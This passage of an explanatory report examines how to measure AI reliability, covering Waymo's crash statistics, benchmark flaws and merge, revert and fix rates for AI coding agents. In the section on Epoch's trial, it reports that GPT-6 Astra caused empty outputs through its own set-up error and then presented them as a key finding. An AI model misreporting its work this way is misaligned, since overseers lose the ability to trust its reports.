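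Assumed evidence can far outweigh measured evidence. To claim an error rate below one in 10,000 after 250 clean checks, someone would need prior evidence equivalent to 29,750 clean cases. The new checks would then supply less than 1% of the support, and the claim would depend almost entirely on how well the prior evidence was justified.

Another way to reach a low error rate is to combine two moderately reliable parts. Suppose 300 clean outputs show that a system errs less than 1% of the time, and a checker that finds all of 300 planted errors is shown to miss less than 1% of them. Multiplying the two rates gives about one undetected error in 10,000 outputs, using 600 cases instead of the 30,000 needed to show that rate directly. This works only if the system's real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. Butler and Finelli raise a similar objection to having several separately written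 versions of a program vote on the result. They argue that engineers assume the versions fail independently, but that experiments cannot establish this at very low failure rates. The problem is likely to be worse when one language model checks another, since both may have learned the same mistake.

### Miles needed to judge a driverless car

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher:

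3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance, even with no deaths. One death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

Estimating the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an estimate within 20% of the true value requires about 96 deaths, because random variation in a count shrinks relative to the count as it grows. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at a reported 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that a fleet is no worse than human drivers.

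Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone before putting them on sale. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. The project became Waymo, whose cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car by June 2026, according to its safety data hub. Waymo gathered most of this evidence while carrying passengers rather than in testing beforehand.

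### Waymo's record

Waymo compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same places, regardless of who was at fault. The counts below follow from its published reductions, to within rounding.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
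| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

A count of 3 is small, but chance is unlikely to explain why it is so far below 58. Allowing for random variation in Waymo's count, the reduction in serious crashes is between about 85% and 99%.

With more miles, researchers could judge rarer outcomes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes at 7.1 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, could also show a significant reduction in serious injuries. It split the crashes into eleven types and found no significant increase in any. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes fell by 96%, with an interval from 87% to 99%.

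The improvement varies by crash type. In the latest figures, rear-end injury crashes are down by only 48%. They make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. These figures include crashes in which another driver hits a Waymo car from behind.

Waymo's results for single cities show why a count of zero should be reported with an upper bound. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in three places, but the rule of three gives very different upper bounds on the crash rates there. All rates are per million miles.

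| Area | Millions of miles | Serious crashes | Human rate | Upper bound for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The evidence is strong in Los Angeles and borderline in Austin, while in Atlanta Waymo's true rate could still be higher than the human rate. Similarly, an early study of insurance claims by the reinsurer Swiss Re found no bodily injury claims against Waymo over 3.8 million miles, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.8 per million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that by 25.3 million miles, the reduction in such claims was 92% rather than 100%.

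Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues put the US rate for 2024 at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. At that rate, about 3.3 deaths would be expected over Waymo's distance. A fleet with half that rate would have only a one-in-five chance of driving that far without a death. So a record of few or no deaths is not enough to tell with much confidence whether a fleet is safer than average.

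The evidence that Waymo prevents deaths is still indirect. Serious injuries have fallen, and they often come from the same sorts of crashes as deaths. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful prior evidence, but it comes from the company's own simulator and covers crashes that people had, not new kinds that software might cause. The published comparisons also don't cover freeways, where Waymo still has too few miles.

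### How the human baseline is built

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, while the counts for human drivers come from police records, which omit many minor crashes. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile an hour, and few drivers would report such a collision to the police. Waymo therefore bases its comparison on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which are easier to match across the two sources.

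To get a human crash rate, the researchers divide the number of crashed vehicles, rather than the number of crashes, by miles driven. They include only passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo car that crashes after 100 miles has the same rate as each of those drivers, but would look twice as bad if compared with one crash per 200 miles.

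Waymo also raises the human rate of injury crashes to include those not reported to police, which regulators estimate at 32% of the total. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% rather than 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its results for those outcomes look slightly worse than they should.

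Waymo also adjusts the human rate for location, weighting it by where its cars drive. Scanlon and colleagues report that the first test areas in San Francisco had a lower human crash rate than the county as a whole, but that after the commercial launch the cars moved to busier districts, where the expected human rate was over 30% higher than the county's. The researchers cannot adjust for time of day in the same way, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

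Differences between cities are even larger. In Waymo's comparison, the human injury-crash rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.86. Waymo's rate is 90% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 65% lower in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rates differ, so neither percentage would be a safe forecast for a new city.

### Objections and independent checks

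A common objection is that the average driver sets too low a bar, because the human baseline includes people who are drunk, tired, looking at their phones or driving old cars. That baseline is roughly right for a city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, since the taxis would replace some of that traffic. A sober, careful driver deciding whether to take one needs a baseline of safer drivers, but Waymo says nobody has good enough mileage data to build it. The insurance study also compared Waymo with newer cars, which have better safety equipment, and found 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo.

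*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used Uber drivers in San Francisco as a baseline, since their work is closer to Waymo's. Waymo's cars crashed less often than the human drivers over about a million miles, while those of Cruise, a rival company, crashed much more often over about three-quarters of a million miles.

Another worry is that Waymo wrote much of the research itself. Scanlon and all four co-authors work for the company. They recommend independent oversight, and say researchers should publish human baselines in advance and justify the period they report on, so that it is harder to pick flattering results. Waymo lets anyone download its crash list and mileage, but Hawkins (2026), in an article for The Verge, reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Some of the serious-injury data is missing because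 Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" when it cannot get the police report in time. Even a few unknowns could matter, because there are so few serious crashes that five more would cut the reduction from 95% to 86%.

In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, did its own analysis of the crash reports that all the companies filed from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified. Waymo had 64 of the qualifying crashes in driverless operation over about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

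The result depends on judgement about what a driver would report, but it isn't very sensitive to that judgement. If the researchers had counted twice as many Waymo crashes, the reduction would still have been 37%. The results for individual cities are less reassuring. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but that figure is for injury crashes, covers a longer period, and uses a baseline weighted towards busy districts. Overall, IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, which is almost the same as Waymo's overall figure.

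IIHS still had to get the mileage from Waymo, so it independently checked the crashes but not the miles driven. Waymo would have had to overstate its miles about threefold to hide a crash rate as high as the human one. Other companies have to report crashes but not miles, and none has published enough data to calculate a crash rate. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but had no mileage to compare them with.

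## Why benchmark scores differ from error rates in use

Waymo's crash record comes from ordinary traffic, so it measures what a passenger or a city wants to know. Most AI systems have no such record, and a buyer may have only a benchmark score. That score is the system's success rate on the test's tasks, as marked by the test's scoring method. It can differ from the success rate in use because the tasks differ, the marking is faulty, the system has already seen the test questions, users word their requests differently, or the system succeeds at a task once but not consistently.

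### Which tasks the test includes

Suppose a system errs in 2% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would show an error rate of 11%. In a clinic where 95% of cases are easy, the rate would be

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%

Here the error rate on the benchmark is almost four times the error rate in use. In a clinic where 80% of cases are hard, the error rate would be 16.4%, which is higher than on the benchmark. This calculation, called reweighting, multiplies the error rate for each kind of case by that kind's share of real cases and adds the results.

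Reweighting can also change which system has the lower error rate. In the table, system B makes fewer errors than system A on the even test, but more where most cases are easy.

| System | Easy cases | Hard cases | Even test | 95% easy | 20% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 11% | 2.9% | 16.4% |
| B | 4% | 10% | 7% | 4.3% | 8.8% |

A buyer can do this only if the benchmark reports a separate error rate for each kind of case, and if each kind means the same thing in the benchmark and in use. For example, the benchmark's easy letters come from complete files, but a letter that a clinic considers easy may come from a file with a page missing.

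Test makers have good reason to prefer hard tasks, since a task that every system can do no longer distinguishes between them. The research group Epoch AI, which tests models on work its own staff do, dropped a basic charting task because one model now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. The remaining tasks are better for tracking progress, but they leave out a task that AI does well at Epoch.

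Combining many benchmarks into one number, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. A software company that chose by the overall index would have picked the model with the lower coding score.

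### How the test marks answers

SWE-Bench Pro is a coding benchmark built from past changes to real software projects. A model writes a change to the code, which must then pass a set of tests. OpenAI once recommended the benchmark to other developers, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review confirmed by a researcher found that 27.4% were broken, while a review by software engineers, with five assigned to each task, found that 34.1% were.

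Some tests required details that weren't in the instructions, so they failed code that worked. Some instructions left out a requirement or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little and passed unfinished work. The audit's first screening relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it was better suited to finding tests that fail good work than tests that pass bad work. The engineers did identify tests that pass bad work as the main problem more often than the automated review did, in 9.4% of all tasks compared with 4.1%.

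Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound tasks account for only 70 points, so at least 10 points of that score came from broken ones. A model with that score could have solved anywhere from 72% to 100% of the sound tasks.

Faulty answer keys also distort measures of confidence. Rabanser and colleagues used τ-bench, which tests AI agents on simulated customer service requests, but kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Every agent they compared was more accurate on the clean tasks. Most also looked better calibrated, because an agent that reports high confidence in a correct answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

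A benchmark score can be correct and still cover only part of what users need. Arachne's essay *AI's Reliability Gap* describes a benchmark in which the best coding agent wrote working code for 72.6% of tasks but secure code for only 29%. The evaluation group METR asked software maintainers to review AI-written changes and found that code can pass its tests and still be unfit to merge.

No automatic test can determine whether a legal memo or a design is good, so benchmarks for such work use expert or AI graders. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, has an automated grader that agrees with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agree with each other. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a reason to expect AI graders to do worse in some fields. It describes a faked image of a 3D design that a grader could have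 caught only by opening the design file, and an AI grader that can't reliably operate the software won't make that check.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that models soon matched professionals on GDPval, yet the effect on the economy stayed small. That small effect is weak evidence against the benchmark, because firms also need time to reorganise their work. A more direct problem is that GDPval compares AI work with human work, so a system could win most comparisons and still make a serious error in some of the rest.

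### A trial on real work

Epoch's own trial avoids several of these problems. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and planning research. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt per task, with no human help. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff.

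Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead, each meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those outputs if an employee had submitted it. The two models missed an average of 35% of the requirements, but if an error means an output that someone has to fix before use, their error rate was 100%. Even a system that met each of 20 independent requirements 97% of the time would produce a faultless piece of work only 54% of the time.

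In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these blanks as a key finding about the models it was testing. The mistake would have been serious if nobody had noticed it, and a reader of the finished report would have had to check the set-up to see it.

In November, Epoch published results for six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index, had about the same index score, but on Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

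The index and the trial measure different things. Arachne notes that the index takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across different settings, whereas an employer gets whatever the model produces at the time. The 17-point gap is still a rough figure, because in a trial of about a dozen tasks, very different results on two or three could account for most of it. Another employer's work might also favour the other model. The result gives a buyer good reason to try both models on its own tasks, but not to assume that Fable would lead by 17 points there.

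### Whether the model has seen the questions

Many benchmarks are public, so a model's training text may include the questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. It raises the score without making the model better at new work.

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested how rewording questions affects scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. They had a language model reword 100 questions from six subjects so that each described its key terms instead of naming them, while the correct answers stayed the same. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. It fell by 19.8 points each in law and ethics, but by only 2.1 points in history.

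The subject figures are imprecise because each comes from about 17 questions. The paper's averages are also inconsistent. Its table by subject gives 66% for the original questions, which would make the drop 11.5 points rather than 7. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original wording, barely better than guessing among four options, which suggests a fault in the set-up. GPT-4o scored almost 9 points higher when the questions were only paraphrased. All six models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

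Even a solid drop in scores would not prove that the models had memorised the answers, because a description takes an extra step to decode and the study did not test people to measure how much harder the rewording made the questions. The study's web search found copies of test questions most often in science and mathematics (18.1%), compared with 12.7% in professional subjects and 10.3% in the humanities. If memorisation were the main cause, scores should have fallen most in science and mathematics. The study is stronger evidence that wording affects scores than that contamination explains the effect.

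New material is a better test of whether a model is relying on memorised answers. Epoch's researchers had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game almost ten years old and widely discussed online, and then its 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games on the original's hardest setting and 35% on the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate doesn't mean that Astra plays the sequel better. But a model that had merely memorised advice about the original would probably have done badly at the sequel.

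### How people ask and what they do with the answer

Benchmark tasks usually contain everything needed to solve them, but real requests often don't. Arachne describes a benchmark that removes information from coding and database tasks and gives the agent a simulated user to ask. At launch, models with the full information solved 75% to 89% of tasks at least once in three attempts. With information missing, they solved 4% to 24%. They often failed because they didn't ask the user for what was missing. The same problem arises when patients describe their symptoms to a chatbot.

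Rabanser and colleagues tested wording directly, as part of a study of 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. They divide reliability into four dimensions taken from safety engineering:

- consistency, or whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task;
- robustness, or whether it copes with changes in wording, data formats and faulty tools;
- predictability, or whether its stated confidence matches its results;
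- safety, or how often it breaks a rule and how much harm that does.

One study tested robustness by giving agents five rewordings of each task, changing the names and formats of data, and making tools fail at random. Most models handled tool failures and altered formats well, but their performance varied much more when tasks were reworded. A score from one fixed set of instructions may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will handle the public's requests.

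Outcomes in use can be better than a benchmark score suggests because reviewers catch some of the errors. People may also learn which tasks a system does badly and stop giving it those tasks. Neither protection exists when an agent acts alone. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

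### How often a success repeats

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row and an almost 100% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. Benchmarks report both kinds of figure, under names that are easy to confuse. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Someone who can check eight drafts and keep the best needs pass@k, while a company whose agent handles refunds unsupervised needs pass^k.

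The 43% figure also depends on every task being equally likely to go wrong. If the agent instead always succeeded at 90% of tasks and always failed at the rest, its average would still be 90%, but 90% of tasks would succeed eight times in a row. The company could then find the failing tasks and give them to people, whereas with random failures it has to check everything or accept the losses.

Arachne quotes two benchmark results that show the difference between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly. On a benchmark of banking support, the best agent succeeded on about 37% of single attempts and four times in a row 21% of the time. If every task had the same 37% chance, four in a row would happen only 2% of the time, so the agent must solve some tasks reliably and others almost never. On a tax benchmark, the best model scored about 78% on one attempt and 29% on five in a row. The 29% is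 almost exactly 0.78^5, the result expected if every question were equally hard for the model. Since real questions vary in difficulty, whoever published the 29% may have calculated it from the 78% instead of running the test five times.

Rabanser and colleagues did run every task five times. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

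The consistency score equals 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36. Consistency was modest for every model, including the newest, and smaller models often matched or outperformed larger ones. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 research and file-handling tasks.

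Predictability improved unevenly. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, however, they were no better at giving correct answers more confidence than wrong ones. An agent that states 80% confidence on every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users choose which outputs to check. Newer models also broke fewer rules in customer service, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

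The study covers only two benchmarks, with one set of supporting software for each, and a language model judged the rule violations. Newer models have since overtaken the newest ones it tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. High accuracy also limits how far consistency can lag behind, since by the formula above an agent with 99% average accuracy must have a consistency of at least 0.96. The finding that reliability lags therefore applies to work at which agents still fail fairly often, and it may not hold as accuracy rises.

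Repeated runs also show how bad the worst result can be. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex 5.2 the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition and ran the same prompt 20 times. Each run had to produce one program to estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 datasets. Three programs failed to run. Eight were about as accurate as middling entries from the original human experts. Five had extreme errors, including two of more than 100 billion standard deviations. For comparison, statisticians regard an effect of 0.8 standard deviations as large.

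The most extreme errors might do little harm, because anyone who looked at the numbers would see they were absurd. A program whose typical error was about 3 standard deviations would be more dangerous, since its output could pass for a real result. These results come from one task and one model that has since been replaced by newer ones, so the proportions may not hold today. But a user who ran the prompt once could have received any of the 20 programs.

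### Evidence from failed deployments

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, draw on 28 deployments in education, healthcare, software and law to argue that good benchmark results often fail to carry over into use, for three reasons. In "proxy displacement", developers measure something convenient, such as fluency, instead of what users need. "Temporal collapse" means treating performance at one moment as lasting ability, as when students finish more exercises with AI but learn less. In "distributional concealment", a good average hides bad results for some groups, which is the case-mix problem applied to people.

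The examples make these causes plausible but don't show how common they are. The paper doesn't explain how the cases were chosen, and it gives their number as 28 in one place and 25 in another. Nearly all are failures or shortcomings, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. If 28 of 2,000 systems with good scores had disappointed in use, the same list would support a much milder conclusion. The paper's argument is about generative AI, but some of its cases involve other kinds of systems, including COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and a hospital system that missed 67% of sepsis cases.

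### What benchmarks do well

Benchmarks are good for comparing systems because every system gets the same tasks. A clinic that compares one supplier's March letters with another's April letters can't tell whether one system is better or one month was easier. A large benchmark lead on tasks like the clinic's own is good evidence of a better system, but a small lead on a general index is not, as the results for Fable and Astra show.

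Benchmarks can also expose failures before anyone gets hurt. A dangerous combination of drugs might come up once a month in a clinic, but a test can include 200 such cases. If the system misses 30 of them, the clinic has found a problem that a year of ordinary use might not have revealed. That 15% miss rate is enough reason not to let the system choose doses alone, even though it doesn't measure the error rate in use.

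Buyers should first check whether the benchmark is sound. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart announced four new reviews of benchmarks by Epoch. One found the benchmark sound and three found it flawed. Four other benchmarks came with too little information to judge. For a system that passes a sound benchmark, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving it from a closed pilot into real use. They consider these minimums necessary but not sufficient, and recommend that monitoring continue once the system is in use.

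## Coding: benchmark results and what happens after code is merged

Software is the easiest field for monitoring AI outputs after release, because programmers already keep most of the necessary records. Tests run within minutes of a change. Version control, the system that stores a project's history, logs every commit (a saved set of edits) with its date, author and affected lines. When a change proves faulty, somebody usually reverts it or corrects it with another change, which is also logged. Researchers can therefore estimate an error rate by comparing the number of later corrections with the number of merged changes, without paying anyone to review a sample.

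Commit logs don't show errors that were fixed before the code was committed. *Between the Commits* (2026) used session transcripts to study a codebase written entirely by AI. In 15 of 105 rounds of code generation (14.3%), Claude introduced an error that it corrected before any commit. Eight of these errors were in the tests, four were in the program itself, and three were failures to update a test after a correct change. Leaving out such errors matters to someone who wants to use a first draft without running it, but not to someone deciding whether to rely on merged code.

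### Passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects. An agent writes a patch for each issue, and automated tests check whether it works. In March 2026, METR published a study of whether the projects' maintainers would accept the patches that pass.

METR recruited 4 active maintainers from 3 of the projects and had them review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the issues. Five models had written the pull requests, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each pull request. They either accepted it or requested changes and gave their main reason.

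The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers apparently disagree with one another, or change their own minds, about what is good enough. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

Acceptance was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated score after this adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests in about 58% of attempts, while maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection. To check this assumption, it had maintainers look at failing patches for 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one.

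The adjustment is the weakest part of the calculation. It assumes that maintainers are equally strict about good patches from people and from AI. The 68% also comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and varying the baseline across that range would change the gap from about 16 points to 29. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Even if the gap were only 16 points, a buyer who read the test score as the share of issues solved to a maintainer's satisfaction would overestimate that share substantially.

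Some maintainers rejected patches for failing to fix the issue or for breaking other code. Others objected to code quality, such as wordy code or a disregard for the project's conventions. Code quality matters less for a script needed for one afternoon than for a project that will be maintained for ten years. But even when METR relaxed the standard and counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models scored only about half as well as on the automated tests.

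METR notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human authors usually revise their work after review, and that better prompting might fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, on old issues whose human solutions they may have recognised. However, METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The study covers one benchmark and one set of agent software, and its newest model is more than a year old. Acceptance also seemed to be improving more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but this difference was no longer significant when METR looked only at models that led the field when released. For these reasons, subtracting 24 points from a current model's score would not reliably estimate how often maintainers would accept its code.

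### What a merge rate measures

In METR's study the maintainers' decisions were hypothetical. Real decisions are available in AIDev, a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub between December 2024 and July 2025. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, extended this dataset to November 2025 and analysed 9,428 agent pull requests in 489 popular Python projects. After adjusting for differences between projects, they estimated that maintainers merged 84% of pull requests from Claude Code, 74% from OpenAI's Codex, 64% from Cursor, 60% from GitHub Copilot and 43% from Devin. The unadjusted merge rate for pull requests from people was about 85%.

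Merge rates also varied by task.

| Merge rate | Kinds of task |
|---|---|
| Usually above 80% | Build and automation scripts, dependency updates, documentation, typing errors |
| About 60% to 80% | User interfaces, logging, type checking, new functions |
| Below 60% at times | Connecting software to language models, evaluating models, templates for structured data |

People close pull requests for many reasons, so the share that goes unmerged is not an error rate. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites an analysis by Peralta and colleagues in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. Some of the others were rejected because somebody had already solved the problem another way.

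A merge is equally weak evidence that the code was right. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also cite Duma and colleagues, who found no record of human review for 61.4% of agent pull requests. People may have read some of these without leaving a record. But a project that merges most changes unread will have a high merge rate whatever the quality of the code. At the company He and colleagues studied, the merge rate stayed almost flat while human review became much rarer.

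### Reverts and follow-up fixes

What happens to code after it is merged is better evidence of reliability. Two studies from September 2026 used AIDev to examine this, and their results appear to contradict each other.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, tracked 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days to see which were reverted. The revert rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The other three agents' rates were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. The pooled rate for all five agents is about 7.7%, well below the human rate, but Codex supplied three-quarters of the agents' merges. Without Codex, the agents' rate is about 13%.

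Takerngsaksiri and colleagues instead searched for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes, were merged within 30 days and edited at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether each one repaired a problem that the original change had introduced. A person rechecked a sample of the fixes the model accepted and agreed with 90% of them. The model accepted fixes for 74 of 2,012 agent merges (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 human merges (2.34%).

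The odds of a fix are the number of merges with a fix divided by the number without one. The researchers compared agents and people within the same 218 projects and found that the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). That is about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merges.

The two measures even rank the agents differently.

| Agent | Reverted within 90 days | Verified fix within 30 days |
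|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |

Codex has the lowest revert rate and the highest fix rate. (The fix rates for Cursor and Claude Code come from only 153 and 63 merges.)

One reason is that reverts and fixes are different events. A team will probably patch a small fault in a useful change, so a revert count will miss it. The team may also revert code that worked because it changed its mind about a feature. Kraishan's method is also indirect. It checks the file that a pull request changed most and flags any later commit whose message looks like a revert, so it can wrongly count a pull request as reverted when the commit reversed someone else's change to the same file. Fix counts miss faults that surface after 30 days and repairs made in a different file.

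The studies also compare agent and human code from different sets of projects. Kraishan's human sample comes from 810 projects, but only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests come from those projects. If projects differ in how readily they revert code, pooling them can reverse a comparison, as in these invented figures.

| Project type | Agent merges | Reverted | Human merges | Reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
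| Busy | 1,000 | 150 (15%) | 900 | 108 (12%) |
| Quiet | 4,000 | 120 (3%) | 100 | 2 (2%) |
| Both | 5,000 | 270 (5.4%) | 1,000 | 110 (11%) |

The agents do worse in both types of project but look twice as good overall, because they mostly work where reverts are rare. A comparison within projects would show whether Kraishan's data contain such a reversal. Matching hardly matters in the data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, where the odds ratio is about 1.6 with or without it. Their odds ratio is mostly about Codex and Devin, though, because they had to cut the data off in June 2025 to give people and agents the same observation period, which left only four merges from Cursor and no verified fixes for Copilot.

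Finally, nobody assigned tasks to agents and people at random. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that documentation was the most common task for agents in their sample, and a mistake in a help page seldom leads to a revert. If developers give agents the easy work, a low failure rate partly reflects the choice of work. The reverse can happen if developers give agents tedious bugs that nobody else could solve. Neither study compares agents and people on the same kinds of task.

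Of the two studies, the fix study gives better evidence on whether agent code needs more repair, because a person or an automated system examined each pair of changes and the main comparison is within projects. It found a modest gap, and the lower end of the interval is close to no difference.

### Busy authors and faulty code

Any count of later fixes is also hard to interpret, because developers who use AI heavily produce more changes of every kind. More fixes will therefore follow their work even if it contains no extra faults.

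He and colleagues tested for this with a placebo, an outcome that faulty code should not affect. In the company they studied, after an AI-labelled pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same code repository within seven days than after other pull requests. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which was the placebo outcome. The estimated difference between the two effects was 0.3 points, well within what chance would produce (p = 0.78). Nearly all of the apparent excess of bug fixes therefore reflected extra activity.

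This result is reassuring but imprecise, because the researchers could not see which files each change touched. A "follow-up fix" might have had nothing to do with the earlier pull request. At that company, 45.5% of pull requests had such a follow-up within a week, whereas Takerngsaksiri and colleagues verified fixes for 2% to 4% over a month. So many unrelated fixes could easily hide a small rise in real faults. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did not run a placebo test, but they required each fix to repair the original change, which should remove most of the effect of busy authors.

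### Tracing bugs to their origin

Another method, the SZZ algorithm, traces bugs back to the commits suspected of introducing them. It finds commits whose messages mention a fix, looks at the lines they changed, and identifies the earlier commit that last altered those lines.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues applied it to 2,275 merged agent pull requests and 2,275 human ones from the same projects and periods. They divided each project's use of agents into four equal stages. In every stage, agent pull requests were less likely than human ones to contain a suspect commit. The difference was statistically significant only in the last stage, and even there it was negligible in size.

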